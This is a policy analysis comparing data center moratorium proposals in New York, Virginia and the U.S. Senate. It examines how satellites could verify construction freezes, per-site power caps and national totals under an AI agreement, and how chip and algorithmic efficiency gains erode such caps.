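On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that made New York the first state with a moratorium on large data centers. The table compares it with a bill that State Senator Russet Perry proposed in Virginia that October and with a federal bill from Senator Bernie Sanders. Its sources are Davis Polk's summary of the order, *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026); Potomac Local News' report on the Virginia bill, *Perry proposes statewide data center moratorium bill* (2026); and the official text of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*.

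| | New York order | Virginia bill | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | 50 MW | None reported | Over 20 MW with dense cabinets or liquid cooling; none for sites that run AI "at scale" |
| What stops | Discretionary state environmental permits for building or expanding | State and local approvals, including for grid connections and on-site generation | Building and upgrading |
| Unfinished projects | Continue if the permit application was complete before July 14 | Stop if they still need an approval | Stop |
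| End | When the state finishes an environmental study | July 1, 2030, three years after it starts | When Congress passes laws on AI safety, workers and data centers |
| Main motive | Electricity costs and the environment | Electricity bills and transmission lines | Safety from AI, and jobs |

Only the federal bill treats AI itself as the danger. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Bernie Sanders, calls it a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June that also covers expansions, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* reported in March that neither chamber was likely to advance the proposal. In Virginia,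 the concern is crowding, with more than 680 data centers in operation or planned, according to Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Virginia lawmakers propose moratoriums on new data centers* (2026). Legislators there will debate Perry's bill and several others in January. An earlier proposal, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1515* (2026), would have stopped local approvals until utilities had met pending requests for power, or until July 2028.

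A law's purpose affects what it measures. Virginia requires a site assessment for large data centers, which Code of Virginia's *Siting of data centers; site assessment* (2026) defines as those expected to need 100 megawatts or more from an electric utility. A data center with its own gas turbines could apparently use several times that much power without needing an assessment. This definition makes sense if the aim is to protect the grid, but an agreement about AI would have to count power from every source.

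The New York order is narrower than most headlines suggest. Izaguirre (2026), in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*, reported a ban on construction, but Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), in *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause*, says the order is not a blanket prohibition because it only tells one state agency to withhold certain permits. Foley & Lardner (2026), in *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, explains that a developer who needs only local approval can still build. Kosek and Lee (2026), however, warn builders in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction* that the order "reaches further than its text first suggests". The length of the pause is also unclear. The governor's press release promised up to one year, but the order sets no deadline (Phillips Lytle, 2026).

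The order also exempts facilities used primarily for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research. Foreign analysts couldn't ask for evidence of that use, as New York officials can, and a government could easily describe an AI data center as a research facility. An agreement that relied on satellites would therefore have to omit exemptions based on purpose.

### Wording that satellites could check

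An outside observer could not get all the information needed to verify compliance with any of the three measures. The New York threshold depends on how much power a site can consume, which an analyst can only estimate. The federal bill adds a test of whether a cabinet receives at least 20 kilowatts or liquid runs to the individual components, and both the cabinets and the liquid lines are indoors.

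An agreement could instead define a site as "large" if its outdoor cooling units could remove more than, say, 100 megawatts of heat under an agreed counting rule. A threshold as low as the federal bill's 20 megawatts would be hard to enforce from orbit, because small data centers may have no distinctive features.

Floor area is a less reliable guide to a data center's power than its cooling equipment. Cuddy & Feder's *New York's First in Nation Statewide Large Data Center Moratorium* gives 150,000 square feet, or about 14,000 square meters, as the typical minimum for a 50-megawatt data center. A building that size covers 140 pixels in a free satellite image and is easy to see. But a data center as loosely packed as the one in Ajman would need about 50,000 square meters for the same power, and ordinary warehouses come in both sizes. Analysts can therefore use area to choose which building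 sites to keep watching, but they need to examine the cooling equipment to determine which ones the agreement forbids.

The parties would also have to decide when two neighboring buildings count as one site. The federal bill combines connected sites that have the same owner or controller. Ownership isn't visible from above, so a treaty would do better to use distance, for example by adding up all the cooling within two kilometers.

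A moratorium needs a cutoff date to define what counts as new. The parties could count anything absent from satellite images taken on that date as new, including cooling units added to an existing site. The 1972 freeze on missile silos also used a fixed date.

"Construction" is harder to define. If the agreement forbade clearing land, every new warehouse could cause a dispute. If it forbade only operating a new data center, observers could not object until the warning time had passed. A sensible clause would forbid every stage from the foundations onward and, separately, adding cooling above the threshold to any existing building. Governments could then ask questions when large foundations appeared and make accusations once cooling units arrived.

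How to treat half-built sites may well be the most contentious point. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide pause because it made no exception for a data center already under contract, according to Good Good Good's *New York Governor Kathy Hochul establishes the nation's first statewide moratorium*. New York allowed projects to continue if their paperwork was complete, which satellites cannot check. An agreement could instead allow work to continue only on buildings that had a finished roof on a chosen date.

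Exempting every project already under way would delay a moratorium's effect by roughly the time it takes to build a data center. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that AI data centers in the United States used about 5 gigawatts and would need 20 to 30 by late 2027. Since large sites take about two years to build, companies must already have started, or been about to start, most of the sites that would supply that increase. A moratorium that began then with such an exemption would have done little to limit capacity before 2028.

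Stopping work on half-built sites would also leave finished shells, some with cooling already installed, that a state could quickly fill with servers if it abandoned the agreement. The parties might therefore require owners to remove the cooling units from halted buildings, which satellites could confirm.

### How much warning construction gives

A large building site is easy to see in free images, but a data center is harder to tell apart from other large buildings until its cooling equipment arrives. The main strength of a moratorium is that a prohibited data center takes many months to build, and the evidence stays in place throughout.

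| Project | Period | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, in a former factory | Reported conversion time | 4 |
| Fastest gigawatt site that Epoch AI tracked in late 2025 | Start of construction to 1 GW | 12 |
| Abilene, Texas | Start of construction to 1.2 GW, as planned | 24 |
| First Google building in Omaha | Land clearing to operation | 29 |
| Ajman, UAE, 100 MW | Construction yards in place to planned opening in December 2026 | 31 |
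| Fourth Huawei building at Horinger | First land clearing on the campus to expected opening in December 2026 | 38 |
| Slowest gigawatt site that Epoch AI tracked in late 2025 | Start of construction to 1 GW | 43 |

A data center's size seems to affect its construction time less than one might expect. Ajman is a twelfth the size of Abilene but will take longer to build if both keep to their plans. This helps verification, because a violator could not save much time by building a 100-megawatt site instead of a gigawatt one.

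If clouds and a backlog of unexamined images delayed the observer by a month, the first earthworks at a new gigawatt site would give 11 to 42 months of warning before the site reached full size, and about 23 months at a site like Abilene. The useful warning is somewhat shorter, because a campus usually opens building by building. At Horinger, three buildings were running while the fourth was unfinished.

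Nearly all the warning time has to come from the construction period, because the training that follows can be short. Epoch AI puts the Abilene data center's planned capacity at 2 × 10²¹ operations per second. At a third of that speed, it would need nine days to do all the computation that went into Grok 4.

The early warning is also ambiguous. Cooling units normally go in after the roof, and at Ajman workers were still putting on the roof 18 months after the construction yards appeared and 13 months before the planned opening. If a government waited for cooling equipment before it objected, and builders installed it in the last quarter of the schedule, the observer's one-month delay would leave two months of warning for a 12-month project, five for a 24-month project, and about ten for the slowest project in the table.

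A few months is not long for diplomacy, given that the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar lasted six years. Governments would be wise to raise doubts when foundations are laid, even though some of the buildings will turn out to be warehouses. Signs of a large construction workforce can help in the meantime. About 3,000 people were working at Abilene in July 2025, and the parked cars and temporary facilities of a workforce that size probably show up in images long before the chillers do.

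A state in a hurry might also build faster than anyone has so far. Epoch AI notes that xAI was told Colossus 1 would take two years, then reportedly finished it in four months. xAI started with an existing factory, so this doesn't show that anyone could build a gigawatt site from bare ground that fast, but it does suggest that ordinary commercial schedules are a poor guide to how fast a data center can be built.

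### What a building freeze leaves open

Developers under a moratorium would still want more computation, and they could get it in several ways without building a large new data center.

A violator could convert an existing factory or warehouse, as xAI did, so that satellite images would show only new cooling and power equipment. If the conversion were as fast as xAI's and that equipment appeared halfway through, observers would have two months of warning, and checking only once a month could use up half of that time. The clause against adding cooling to existing buildings prohibits such a conversion, but someone would have to be watching that particular building to detect it. Converting a large Bitcoin mine would be even harder to detect. The one at Rockdale, Texas, already has the power and cooling, so replacing its computers with AI chips might change fairly little outside.

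Companies could also build just below the size limit. In Orangetown, New York, the operator DataBank wants to add 15 megawatts to a data center. Its lawyer told the Rockland County Business Journal that both phases together stay under 50 megawatts and that the state order does not apply. Davis Polk advises clients with early-stage projects to consider whether they can restructure them to fit under the threshold. The New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* reports that the state legislature passed a stricter bill with a limit of 20 megawatts. Foley & Lardner wrote in August that Hochul had not signed it.

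Twenty 49-megawatt sites together have almost as much power as a single one-gigawatt site. Satellites could photograph all twenty, but not the cables connecting them or the contracts that put them under one company's control. Analysts also could not be sure that each site was legal, because the cooling model's typical error could easily make a 49-megawatt site look like anything from 35 to 69 megawatts.

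Developers could get around a moratorium through distributed training, which means training one AI model on chips at several separate sites. In late 2025, Epoch AI expected companies to mostly avoid this for two years, because single sites were growing fast enough and long-distance networks add points of failure. A moratorium would remove the first reason. Developers would then probably accept the extra failures, so the moratorium would slow them down without stopping them. Limiting the combined size of all new sites would help, but verifying that limit would require finding every small site.

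Companies from a country that signed could also rent computers in a country outside the agreement. The distance would add little delay. Epoch AI calculates that a signal from Texas takes about 50 milliseconds to reach Tokyo, while a model needs about ten seconds to write a typical long answer. Satellites can count data centers in a third country as well as anywhere else, but they can't show who is renting the computers inside.

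Electricity supply limits how much data center construction could move to countries outside a moratorium. The 30 gigawatts that American AI data centers might need by late 2027 equal about 25 percent of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90 percent of Britain's. But a single campus of 3.3 gigawatts, the planned size of Microsoft's Fairwater, would need only 2.5 percent of Japan's or 9 percent of Britain's. An agreement between the United States and China could therefore survive with most small countries outside it, but several countries with spare power would undermine it if they chose to sell that power to data centers. The U.S. Senate bill tries to prevent this by banning exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws, a ban that would need enforcement by customs services rather than satellites.

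### Refitting a 300-megawatt data center

The largest gap is replacing old chips in existing buildings. Epoch AI's estimates for Google's site in Omaha imply about 506 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power in the first building and about 1,405 in the third, which opened two years later and has newer chips. At those densities, replacing the older generation with the newer one in a 300-megawatt data center would raise its capacity from about 150,000 to about 420,000 H100-equivalents.

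before: 300 MW × 506 ≈ 152,000 H100-equivalents

after: 300 MW × 1,405 ≈ 422,000 H100-equivalents

The refit multiplies the site's computing capacity by almost 2.8. At a third of peak speed, the old chips would need 58 days for the computation that went into Grok 4, and the new ones would need 21. To get the same increase with the old chips, the owner would have to add about 530 megawatts of IT power in new buildings, which any observer would notice.

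Replacing a data center's ordinary servers with AI servers that use the same total power doesn't change the amount of heat, so the cooling towers outside can stay as they are. The new servers would also fit, since 3,000 AI cabinets use as much power as 30,000 ordinary ones. An older building may need new pipes to carry liquid coolant to the chips, and it might need different outdoor units if it relied on blowing air through the rooms. A satellite could photograph those units, along with delivery trucks and perhaps fans that stop for a few weeks, but routine maintenance could explain all of that. If the building already had liquid cooling, the delivery trucks might be the only visible sign.

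The 2.8 figure depends on which chips Epoch AI assumed were in Omaha, but whatever those chips were, owners can keep refitting as long as new chips do more computation per watt. How restrictive a freeze still is after several years depends on how much that efficiency improves each year. It also depends on how many new chips the owners can buy, which a building freeze doesn't limit.

The federal bill tries to close this gap by forbidding "upgrading" as well as building, which probably covers new chips, and it lets the Secretary of Energy enforce the ban with subpoenas and inspections. Two governments could put the same word in a treaty, but with only satellites, neither could tell whether the other was obeying it. They could still check that no cooling units had been added, and so limit the building to about 300 megawatts, whatever chips were inside.

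## Power caps and bans on gigawatt-scale sites

A power limit would let a country keep building data centers up to an agreed number of megawatts. Observers would have to estimate power, and their estimates would contain errors. How much those errors matter depends on whether the limit applies to every data center, only to the largest ones, or to a country's total power.

### Three limits and what each one measures

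A per-site cap limits the capacity of each data center, for example to 150 megawatts of IT power. To check it, an observer has to estimate the capacity of every site that might be near the limit. A ban on sites above one gigawatt is also a per-site cap, but the limit is so high that an observer can ignore nearly all data centers and study a handful. A national total limits the combined capacity of all the data centers in a country, so the observer has to find them all and add up their capacities.

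A high threshold leaves few sites in doubt because few are close to it, though it doesn't make any single estimate more accurate. Epoch AI's estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4, so a site with exactly one gigawatt could easily be estimated at anything from 710 megawatts to 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Data centers* covers 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts, an average of 159 megawatts each. A 150-megawatt cap would probably leave dozens of them in doubt, while a one-gigawatt cap leaves three. With errors of the usual size, a 500-megawatt site would be mistaken for a gigawatt one less than one time in 200.

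Some of this advantage would disappear once the limit took effect, because companies would build 990-megawatt sites. But few could afford many of them. Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

A round number also makes it easier to agree on a margin, since nobody thinks the danger starts at exactly one gigawatt. The margin would have to be large. A government would need an estimate of about 1.54 gigawatts to be 95 percent confident that a site exceeded one gigawatt, by the same calculation that gave 770 megawatts for a 500-megawatt cap. The parties would also have to specify whether the cap applied to IT power or facility power. Stargate Abilene in Texas has 824 megawatts of IT power, but at a typical peak PUE of 1.3 its facility power is almost 1.1 gigawatts.

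Measurement errors partly cancel in a national total. Suppose a treaty limits a country to 10 gigawatts, and the country has exactly that in 20 sites of 500 megawatts each. If the errors at different sites are unrelated, the estimated total would exceed about 11 gigawatts only one time in twenty. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because every estimate uses the same cooling formula, the level exceeded one time in twenty rises to about 14 gigawatts.

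Missing sites are a bigger problem. If Epoch AI's database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and the other sites do as much computation per megawatt, the world total is about 34 gigawatts. The 46 percent figure is so uncertain that the total could be anywhere from 20 to 52 gigawatts. A government would search more thoroughly than Epoch AI, which mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 or will have less than about 100 megawatts when complete, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). But smaller sites are harder to find, and together they can use a lot of power.

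Counting a country's power stations wouldn't reveal how much power its AI data centers use either, because their share is too small. Epoch AI calculates that the 30 gigawatts American AI data centers might need by late 2027 equal about 5 percent of average US generating capacity, and would be only 2.5 percent of China's.

### Whom a gigawatt ban would affect

In early December 2026, Epoch AI listed two data centers with more than a gigawatt of IT power, both in the United States. China may have one too. In July, Bloomberg reported that Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer, had finished building a gigawatt-class data center that uses only Chinese chips and that part of it was already running, according to TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026). The table lists these sites and the next largest that Epoch AI tracks.

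| Site | Country | Owner | IT power | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | United States | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | December 2026 | Epoch AI |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | United States | Amazon | 1,037 MW | October 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | United States | Oracle | 824 MW | December 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Prometheus, Ohio | United States | Meta | 676 MW | December 2026 | Epoch AI |
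| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | United States | Microsoft | 636 MW | December 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Z.ai's site, location undisclosed | China | Z.ai | "1GW-class", partly operating | July 2026 | Bloomberg, via TechNode |

A single estimate would have to reach 1.54 gigawatts to justify an accusation, and neither of the two largest sites reaches that level. Colossus 2 was below even one gigawatt until recently, and Epoch AI still estimated it at 946 megawatts on November 6.

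New Carlisle is the closest to the line, and its power is the hardest to estimate from orbit. Like many Amazon data centers, it has no outdoor cooling units to count. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* uses satellite images mainly to date when each of the 18 buildings was ready, assuming that a building starts operating about five months after its roof is complete. It estimates about 57 megawatts for each of the first 16 buildings, but that figure doesn't come from the images. It depends partly on filings and on an interview in which the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 chips were running there. Without those sources, an observer couldn't tell 18 buildings of 57 megawatts from 18 buildings of 40, which would total only 720 megawatts.

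A ban would affect far more sites within two years. The five largest that Epoch AI expects by 2028 are Fairwater in Wisconsin, New Carlisle, a Stargate site in New Mexico, Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, and Colossus 2. All five are in the United States, and each would have between 1.5 and 2.3 gigawatts. The ban would also affect companies that rent the computers, such as Anthropic, which uses New Carlisle, and OpenAI, which uses Abilene. Epoch AI expects Huawei's campus at Horinger to reach only 351 megawatts in early 2028.

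China would therefore give up less, unless the Z.ai site is as large as reported. The site may lack the chips to use a gigawatt. About 113,000 Huawei chips account for the 170 megawatts at Horinger, so a gigawatt would take about 665,000, or four-fifths of the roughly 812,000 that Huawei shipped in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips*, which gives the shipment figure, argues that China can put up a gigawatt building much faster than it can make the chips to fill it. A limit on installed capacity would still count all of the building's cooling and power equipment, even if there were too few chips to use it.

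### What counts as one site

Epoch AI treats several buildings as one data center if they are near each other (usually less than 10 kilometers apart), have the same chip owner or operator, and run AI hardware. The buildings don't have to share a network. This definition works well for a database but would give odd results in a treaty.

SpaceXAI's two campuses in Memphis could count as one site or two. They are at least 12 kilometers apart, judging by their distances from the Southaven turbines. Epoch AI counts them as two data centers, while Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10 Hyperscale Data Centre Companies* describes Colossus as a single facility of three buildings with about a gigawatt of power. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, the older campus has 340 megawatts. In early November the two campuses together had almost 1.3 gigawatts, but neither had one gigawatt alone. Whether SpaceXAI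 was over the limit would have depended on whether the treaty grouped campuses within 10 kilometers of each other or within 15.

The 10-kilometer rule depends on ownership, which a satellite can't see. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus at a business park in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI found data centers belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. The rule counts these as separate sites because their owners differ. Ownership is also a poor guide to who controls the computation. Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI and uses Amazon's New Carlisle site, so one developer has about 1.4 gigawatts at sites with different owners.

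A treaty's limit could apply regardless of ownership, because treaties bind governments, not companies. If the three companies in New Albany together exceeded the limit, the US government would have to decide which of them should cut back. A foreign observer would only need to add up their cooling equipment.

A rule based on distance alone can also group too many buildings into one site. If building A is 9 kilometers from B, and B is 9 kilometers from C, a simple 10-kilometer rule joins all three, and in a crowded area the chain could extend across a whole county. A better rule would limit capacity to one gigawatt within any circle 10 kilometers across, which anyone with a map and the capacity estimates could check. The two-kilometer distance suggested for a moratorium would be too short here, since Hyperion alone covers 11 square kilometers.

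Neither rule works well at sea. Small data centers already operate on the seabed off China. Seawater can carry off their heat directly, so they need no fans or cooling towers for an observer to count. A gigawatt of heat, enough to warm about 48 tonnes of water per second by 5 degrees Celsius, is about a twelfth of what is released by the South Korean nuclear plant whose plume researchers followed from space, so thermal images might miss it. The power supply would be easier to find, because a gigawatt site needs either heavy cables to the shore or a large power plant at sea. A treaty would also have to assign data centers in international waters to some country, probably the one whose flag they fly.

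Google and SpaceX have both announced plans for data centers in orbit. Sunlight there delivers about 1,360 watts per square meter, so supplying one gigawatt would take almost 2.5 square kilometers of panels that convert 30 percent of it. The computers would also need over a square kilometer of radiators, since there is no air to carry away their heat. Telescopes on the ground can track objects far smaller than that. But an operator would probably divide the computers among hundreds or thousands of satellites, and the distances between satellites can change constantly, which makes a 10-kilometer rule meaningless. Governments could instead add up the panel area of all the computing satellites that each country has registered, though they would still have to distinguish these from communications satellites, which also have large panels.

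### Training one model at several sites

Even if a rule defined a site perfectly, a developer might still be able to use ten legal sites as one. The simplest way to divide training is to give every site a full copy of the model and a different share of the data. Each site calculates how the model's internal numbers, called parameters, should change, and the sites combine their results before starting the next step. This requires them to exchange about one number per parameter at every step. A slow connection would leave all the chips idle during the exchange, so developers have usually put their chips in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that this made large data centers attractive to regulators, since they were easy to detect and few companies had them.

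Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* calculates what it would take to spread a 10-gigawatt training run over 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each would be next to an existing gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and 4,800 kilometers of private optical fiber would connect them in a ring. The model has 72 trillion parameters, and each number in the exchange takes up 16 bits:

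72 × 10¹² × 16 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits per exchange

1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits ÷ 6 × 10¹⁵ bits per second ≈ 0.19 seconds

Light takes another 0.024 seconds to travel through the fiber, so the exchange takes about 0.22 seconds. The computing in each step takes 4.8 seconds. Even if the chips sat idle during each exchange, a 100-day training run would last at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

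None of the 23 sites would break a gigawatt ban. But training one model across them has only been calculated to work, not tested, and the calculation assumes a connection with 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Companies have done something similar on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 in several data center buildings, which Epoch AI suspects were close together, and Nvidia tested training a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

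Newer methods need much less bandwidth. In a Google method called DiLoCo, each group of chips takes many training steps alone, then sends only the net change in its parameters. Exchanging results every 100 steps instead of every step cuts the data sent to a hundredth. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), also from Google, describes a version that also removes the need for groups to wait for one another. A central program merges the updates that have arrived while the groups keep training, so a slow or broken group doesn't delay the others.

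Google DeepMind (2026) used this method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Epoch AI's plan used about a million times as much bandwidth for a model 6,000 times as large, so Google needed at least 200 times less bandwidth per parameter. In tests on Google's Gemma 4 models, the method matched conventional training on benchmarks.

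Dividing the chips into groups can even make very large training runs more efficient. The Google team simulated 2.4 million chips, each of which failed once a year on average. The chips spent 40 percent of their time on useful work when they ran as a single group, because one failure interrupted all of them, and 86 percent when they were divided into 16 groups. This weakens one argument for keeping everything at one site, that long-distance connections add points of failure. However, the team ran its real experiments on only thousands of chips, and the model it trained across four regions was small by current standards.

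China is also building long-distance networks for AI. In December 2025 it opened one that connects 40 cities with about 55,000 kilometers of fiber, according to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*. The network is reportedly 98 percent as efficient as a single data center, but that figure is weak evidence without details of the training run behind it.

Volunteers who train models over ordinary internet connections are a much smaller concern for a power cap than companies that already own several large sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds that volunteer projects are growing about 20-fold a year but are unlikely to gather as much computing power as the leading developers this decade.

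Epoch AI expects most companies to prefer one large campus if they can get enough power for it. A single campus needs fewer permits, is simpler to engineer, and leaves companies free to use future training methods that may need faster connections. Beyond 10 gigawatts, Epoch AI expects companies to spread out because no single place is likely to have that much electricity. Microsoft already plans to connect its largest data centers for training across regions. A ban on gigawatt-scale sites would therefore mainly hasten a change that some developers are already preparing for.

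### How much training a per-site cap allows

A gigawatt is a lot of computing power. At the density Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 2, a site with one gigawatt of IT power would have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If they ran for 100 days at a third of peak speed, the total would be

2.34 × 10²¹ operations per second × ⅓ × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 6.7 × 10²⁷ operations

That is about 13 times the computation used to train Grok 4. A developer with ten such sites could do almost 130 times as much computation as Grok 4 took, even if distance made training 5 percent slower. A one-gigawatt ban therefore wouldn't stop anyone from training a model much larger than Grok 4, and it would set no upper limit for a company that can build enough sites.

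The ban would still slow the growth of computing capacity at the largest sites to the rate at which chips improve. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute*. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* forecasts that the largest training runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. Under the ban, those runs would need several sites, each with its own land, permits and power supply. This would take longer, but Epoch AI's calculation suggests that it would add little to the price.

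Much of the computation that developers now use for training is also easier to divide among sites than Epoch AI's example. In reinforcement learning, copies of a model attempt many tasks separately, and the results are then used to update its parameters. Copies can also generate artificial training data separately. Sites that do this work need to communicate much less often, so a per-site cap would restrict it even less.

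### Closing the gap, and what it costs

Governments could strengthen a per-site cap by requiring a minimum distance between sites, limiting the total in each region, lowering the cap, or limiting the national total. The options that restrict training most are the hardest to verify.

| Remedy | Effect on a 10-gigawatt training run | Difficulty of checking by satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance between sites | Almost none | Low, once observers know the sites |
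| Regional totals | Moves some sites elsewhere | Moderate, since observers must find every sizable site in the region |
| Per-site cap of 100 MW | Needs at least 100 sites | High, since many sites would be close to the cap |
| National total below 10 GW | Prohibits it | Highest, since observers must find nearly all capacity |

A minimum distance between sites is easy to check but would achieve very little. A signal takes 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of fiber, so 1,000 kilometers adds only 0.005 seconds. Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for each exchange, which is enough for a signal to travel 50,000 kilometers, more than the circumference of the Earth. At Epoch AI's prices, 1,000 kilometers of fiber would cost about $60 million, compared with $39 billion for New Carlisle. A minimum distance would mainly help prevent disputes about whether neighboring campuses are one site.

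Regional caps on total power would prevent a company from building five 900-megawatt campuses around one city, but the company could build them around five cities and train models almost as fast. The caps would limit a country's training computation only if they covered all its regions, which would amount to a national cap.

Lowering the cap makes a large training run harder by spreading it across more sites. A 10-gigawatt run would need 34 sites at 300 megawatts each, or 200 sites at 50 megawatts each. But a lower cap would also cover more ordinary data centers, and satellites could identify the sites less reliably. False alarms would also become more common, since more sites would be right at the cap.

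Satellites could not verify compliance with any threshold low enough to stop distributed training completely. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines this problem for a 2025 draft treaty. Both documents come from MIRI, a research institute that favors halting the development of superhuman AI. The draft would require owners to register any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. In April 2026, MIRI acknowledged that someone could still combine many smaller groups, and proposed an additional limit on the memory of unregistered groups. It expects this limit to nearly double the cost of evasion and to force evaders to use five times as many locations. The proposal also relies on tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and inspecting suspicious sites. These measures may well work in combination, but satellites can't carry out any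 of them.

Of the four remedies, only a national total directly limits how much computation a country can combine in one training run. It would also let companies build sites of any size, which would avoid disputes over whether Colossus is one site or two. But a government could understate its total by leaving out some sites, so an accurate total depends on finding the undeclared ones.

A workable compromise would be a national total that counted only sites above about 100 megawatts, using the circle rule to combine neighboring buildings. One hundred megawatts is near the smallest size that analysts can recognize with some confidence. A state could exploit this gap by building smaller sites, but to add 10 gigawatts that way it would need more than 100 of them, all just below the threshold and at least several kilometers apart. Each would take many months to build, and observers would have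 a good chance of noticing the pattern even if they couldn't prove what any single building was for.

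## How fast a fixed power cap stops limiting capability

If two governments capped every data center at one gigawatt of IT power and both complied for ten years, the cap would still restrict AI less each year. Engineers keep getting more computation out of each unit of electricity, and researchers keep getting more capability out of each unit of computation. SALT I's limits on missile launchers lost much of their effect in a similar way when each missile came to carry several warheads. How long a power cap stays useful depends on how fast both kinds of efficiency improve.

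### The erosion model

Effective training computation measures how much computation a model would have taken to train with the methods of some fixed earlier date. It is the product of five factors:

effective computation = power × operations per joule × running time × share of peak speed achieved × algorithmic efficiency

A joule is one watt for one second, so operations per joule equal operations per second per watt. The cap fixes only the power, so a developer could still train for longer or run the chips closer to their peak speed, but could not keep increasing either for long. Training for a year instead of 100 days gives 3.65 times the computation from the same site, and few developers would want to train one model for much longer than that.

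Operations per joule and algorithmic efficiency can keep rising for many years. If their product grows g-fold a year, the power needed for a fixed capability falls g-fold a year:

power needed after t years = power needed today ÷ gᵗ

years until the power needed falls F-fold = ln F ÷ ln g

For a capability that needs one gigawatt today to fit in 100 megawatts, its power requirement must fall by a factor of F = 10. If the requirement falls 4-fold a year, that takes ln 10 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 1.7 years.

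| Yearly improvement (g) | Years until a 1 GW capability fits in 100 MW | Years until it fits in 10 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 6.8 | 13.7 |
| 4-fold | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 13-fold | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The 1.4-fold case is roughly what better chips alone would achieve. The 4-fold case adds a moderate estimate of algorithmic progress, and the 13-fold case adds a high one. All three assume that a developer trains each model at a single site. A developer that connects several sites can get around a per-site cap without waiting for efficiency gains.

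### Chips

An Nvidia H100 performs up to 1.4 trillion operations per joule on 16-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At the rate in the title, efficiency doubles every two years. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, an overview updated in 2026, still gives roughly the same rate.

Some recent chips have improved faster than 1.4-fold a year. The 2.8-fold difference between Google's Omaha buildings works out to about 1.7-fold a year, but it reflects one company's chips, so 1.4 is the safer figure.

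Even at that rate, gains in computing per watt add up. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, was probably trained on a cluster with a peak speed of 7.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. With Colossus 2's computing speed per watt, matching that peak would take about 3 megawatts of IT power. This comparison favors the new chips because it uses their speed on 8-bit numbers. On 16-bit numbers, the figure would be closer to 6 megawatts, which is still far too small for satellites to recognize reliably.

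Better chips lower a site's power needs only once the owner installs them, and replacing chips may leave almost no trace outside the building. The model also leaves out the cost of replacing them. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown 49 percent a year since 2023, but that rate does not belong in g because a power cap doesn't limit spending.

### Training methods

Researchers usually estimate algorithmic efficiency by comparing models released at different times. If this year's models match last year's test scores with a third of the training computation, efficiency has tripled. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to published results and estimated that efficiency grew about 3-fold a year, which was the standard figure for a while.

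Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the results of many standard tests on a single scale, so that models that never took the same test can be compared. Its main method gives 6-fold a year, and two alternatives give 10-fold and 20-fold. Anson Ho, who led both studies, gives 10-fold as his personal best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4-fold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

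MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate. It tracks the least training computation that any model has needed to reach each level of capability. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a low estimate of 2.1-fold, based on experiments rather than comparisons of published models.

The table multiplies each estimate by 1.4 for better chips.

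| Source | Yearly gain in training efficiency | Range given | Years until a 1 GW capability fits in 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | None | 2.1 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 1.6 |
| Amodei | 4-fold | None | 1.3 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | 1.1 |
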